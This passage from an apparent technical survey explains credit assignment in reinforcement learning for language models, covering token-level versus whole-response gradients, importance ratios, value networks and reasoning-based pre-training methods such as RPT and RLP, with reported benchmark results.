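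The theorem assumes that the score of a response is exactly the sum of its true token rewards, $R(y) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[R(y') \mid s_{t+1}\big]\, \psi_t\Big],$$

where $y'$ is any complete response that begins with $s_{t+1}$, the prefix that includes the chosen token. The proof starts from the policy gradient theorem and adds the rewards before step $t$ to each token's expected return, where they act as a baseline. Past rewards plus expected future ones make up the expected score of the whole response. The score of the one response that the program sampled has the same average, so it can replace the inner expectation.

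The three-token task shows the kind of error the theorem rules out. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for starting with A, −1 for putting B third after that start, and zero otherwise. Every response has the same total as before, so the whole-response update is unchanged. But the one-token gradient for the first logit changes from 0 to 0.25, when the correct value is 0.125 in both cases. Unlike training on the total, one-token training depends on how a developer divides the reward among the tokens.

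He and colleagues say that the result holds for any discount factor. This is because they assume that the score already includes the discounting, with weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ on the reward at step $t$. A grader that reads a finished answer trivially satisfies this assumption if the developer cares only about that answer. If the developer also cares about valid reasoning but the grader checks only the final number, training rewards a correct number even when the reasoning is invalid. He and colleagues recommend adding any available scores for intermediate steps to the total.

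The title of the paper by He and colleagues claims too much, because the theorem concerns only the average update. An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful at a practical sample size. The researchers accept this point and expect methods that estimate the inner expectation to train more efficiently than methods that replace it with one sampled score.

### When the token-level objective is close enough

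The equality between one action and many steps also assumes that the model being trained generated the responses, which is no longer exactly true after repeated updates or when generation and training use different software. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the text. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, compare two objectives:

$$J^{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(y)\right], \qquad J^{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R(y)\right].$$

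The first is the true expected reward, but its ratio is a product over all tokens and varies enormously. The second is what most programs optimise, and its gradient is close to that of the first only while every token ratio stays near 1.

Each ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

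Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the text, as the training software computes it. The first factor measures the numerical discrepancy between the two programs, and the second measures how much the model has changed since it generated the text. The approximation holds only when both factors are near 1.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. They generated responses at lower numerical precision than they used in training, to make the disagreement large. Without a correction for the first factor, training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's update by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the final scores. Suk and Duan, however, consider length normalisation helpful because, in their theory, the largest safe step shrinks as responses get longer. The two findings are compatible because dividing by length makes steps smaller but also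 gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one. Using a smaller step size for all responses avoids that distortion.

When Zheng and colleagues used each batch for several updates, they needed two more safeguards. The first was clipping, which skips tokens whose probability has already moved too far in the intended direction. The second was to replay each token's original route through mixture-of-experts models, where small numerical differences can otherwise send the token through different parts of the network. Replaying the route kept the ratios closer to 1, but it also changed the policy being trained and brought no gain with only one update per batch.

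### A learned value function

A more ambitious repair estimates how much each token changed the chance of success. A *value network*, or critic, predicts the average final reward from each prefix. For rewards of 0 or 1, this is the probability of success, $V(s)$. The change at one token is

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the actual reward $R$ in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ after the last token. In the example, the true values along the response AAB are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and finally 0.

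| Token in AAB | Final reward minus 0.25 | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| First token, A | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second token, A | −0.25 | 0 |
| Third token, B | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The changes assign the blame to the last token alone. They give the correct gradients at all three positions when used as rewards in one-token episodes, because each change is the token's expected return minus a baseline.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm with a value network, mixes the two columns with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Without discounting, a token's advantage is $\delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals $R - V(s_t)$. The network is then only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. With $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ remains, and an error in $V(s_{t+1})$ biases the update because that prefix contains the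 chosen token. At this setting, a network that predicted 0.25 everywhere would give every token but the last a credit of zero, just as one-token training on the final reward does.

Value networks for language models can be nearly uninformative. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's value network barely beat chance when ranking candidate reasoning steps. *TPPO* (2026) describes SPPO, a method that addresses such problems by dropping token-level credit and treating the whole response as one action in a contextual bandit.

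Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, argue that the network has to infer from a prefix both what counts as a correct answer and how the model is likely to continue. They give the network evidence about both by showing it other responses to the same problem, with their rewards. To measure the errors, they restarted generation eight times from each of nine points in 16 responses. The extra responses cut the squared error in the middle third of a response from 0.29 to 0.12.

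They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 new responses to mathematics problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. The untrained model scored 9.48%, and the model trained with GRPO scored 18.96%.

| Value network | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the current response | 17.29 | 11.46 |
| Also sees other responses and their rewards | 16.56 | 29.27 |

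The better network made no difference when used as a baseline, but a large difference when used to assign credit. This is good evidence that the quality of the value estimates determines whether immediate credit works, but weaker evidence that the method beats GRPO in ordinary use. Manvi and colleagues trained the network beforehand on 32 responses per problem and kept it fixed, so the test covers one short round of training with a small model.

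The extra information must not reveal the chosen token or its outcome. Manvi and colleagues also trained a network that was given the complete response and its reward. It learned to repeat the reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

### Fresh continuations

A program can also estimate the value of a prefix by generating several new endings and averaging their final rewards. *VinePPO* replaces PPO's network with such averages and reports consistent gains over PPO on mathematical reasoning tasks. The estimate is unbiased, but the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that the continuations must be independent and that feeding a prefix back into the program as text may not reproduce the exact state in which the model first wrote it.

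The main obstacle is the number of continuations needed to measure a token's effect. At a prefix with a 50% chance of success, the success rate across 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.125, and most tokens change the chance of success by far less. Detecting a change of 0.01 would take thousands of continuations from just before the token and thousands more from just after it, and a long response has thousands of tokens.

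He and colleagues propose TRePO, a version that needs less computation because it samples continuations at a few positions and interpolates between them. To save more computation, it also counts continuations from later prefixes towards the estimates for earlier ones. This introduces a bias that they don't mention. In the three-token task, continuations succeed 25% of the time from the prompt and 50% from the prefix A. Pooling equal numbers of each would put the value of the prompt at 37.5% instead of 25%.

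### Reasoning before each prediction

Some methods train a model to reason before it predicts the next token of an existing text. The model may write thousands of tokens before its prediction, and the reward arrives only after all of them, so these are not one-token episodes even though each predicts a single position in the text.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) introduced the best-known version, RPT. At a chosen position, the model writes several chains of thought, each ending in a prediction. A prediction receives a reward of 1 if it matches the start of the true continuation and stops at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives every token of the thought the same credit. With one-token episodes, the thought would receive no reward and only the prediction would improve. If the model skips the thought and predicts one token, RPT becomes a one-token episode with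 a fixed reward of 1 for a correct prediction, which is equivalent to dynamic fine-tuning rather than cross-entropy.

Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition problems with solutions, using only positions where a smaller model was uncertain. On the easiest group of positions, the original model predicted the next token with 41.6% accuracy without reasoning, and the resulting RPT model reached 45.1% with reasoning. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. The original model had no further training on this kind of text, so some of the gain may come from practice with it. After both models underwent reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the original 52.7%.

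A match with the text is an imperfect test of a prediction. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls it a "pseudo-reward" because many continuations of a passage may be valid. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a graded reward instead. For a thought $c_t$ and the text's next token $x_t$, it is

$$r(c_t) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid s_t, c_t) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The reward is the model's log-probability of the correct token after the thought, minus the log-probability that $\bar p$ gives the same token without a thought. Here $\bar p$ is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model. A thought that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 receives a reward of $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and one that lowers it to 0.05 receives about −0.69.

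RLP treats the reward as a constant and sends gradients only through the thought's tokens. The action is therefore the thought rather than the next token, which comes from the text. Without a thought, RLP would have nothing to train. A developer could then train the prediction $\log p_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ directly, but that is ordinary cross-entropy, to which the one-token identity applies.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also prove that the gains at separate positions add up. Let $\text{CE}$ be the average cross-entropy per token over a text of length $T$. Then

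$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(c_t)\Big] = \text{CE}(\text{without thoughts}) - \text{CE}(\text{with thoughts}).$$

The proof adds up the tokens' log-probabilities and depends on teacher forcing. Each thought affects only one prediction, and the next prefix comes from the text without that thought, so a thought can't help or harm later positions. Tokens within a thought do affect each other, because each one changes what the model writes next. RLP handles this by giving every token in the thought the same credit.

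The table shows average scores in percent on mathematics and science tests. "Further training" means supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Without RLP | With RLP | Without RLP, after further training | With RLP, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.32 | 36.03 | 39.34 | 42.51 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.81 | 61.32 | 65.31 | 68.09 |

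Further training cut the larger model's lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. With equal computation on the smaller model, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%.

Two papers extended the idea in 2026. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* trains a model to think before it predicts a whole passage, and *LoopRPT* applies next-token rewards to models that repeat their internal computation instead of writing out their thoughts.

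*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to these methods. Earlier studies had compared them with fine-tuning on plain text alone, which can weaken a model's tendency to reason at length. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, ordinary next-token training cut their model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%. Tang and colleagues instead mixed 421,000 short solutions with 152,000 long worked-out ones in a single stage of supervised fine-tuning. They started from a 30-billion-parameter base model and finished every run with the same reinforcement learning.

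The mixture averaged 67.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 64.2% for RPT, which used more than 60 times as much computing time on the short solutions. The mixture was far behind RPT before the final stage, so comparing them at that point would have led to choosing the wrong method.

Tang and colleagues also examined what RPT had learned. At the positions its filter selected as hard, the model already predicted about 48% of tokens correctly without reasoning. Training raised accuracy with reasoning from 29% to 55%, but the thoughts were reduced to a few short templates. Neither preventing this nor adding a stage of RPT after the mixed fine-tuning improved the final results. They did not run RLP, whose graded reward has not yet been tested in the same comparison.
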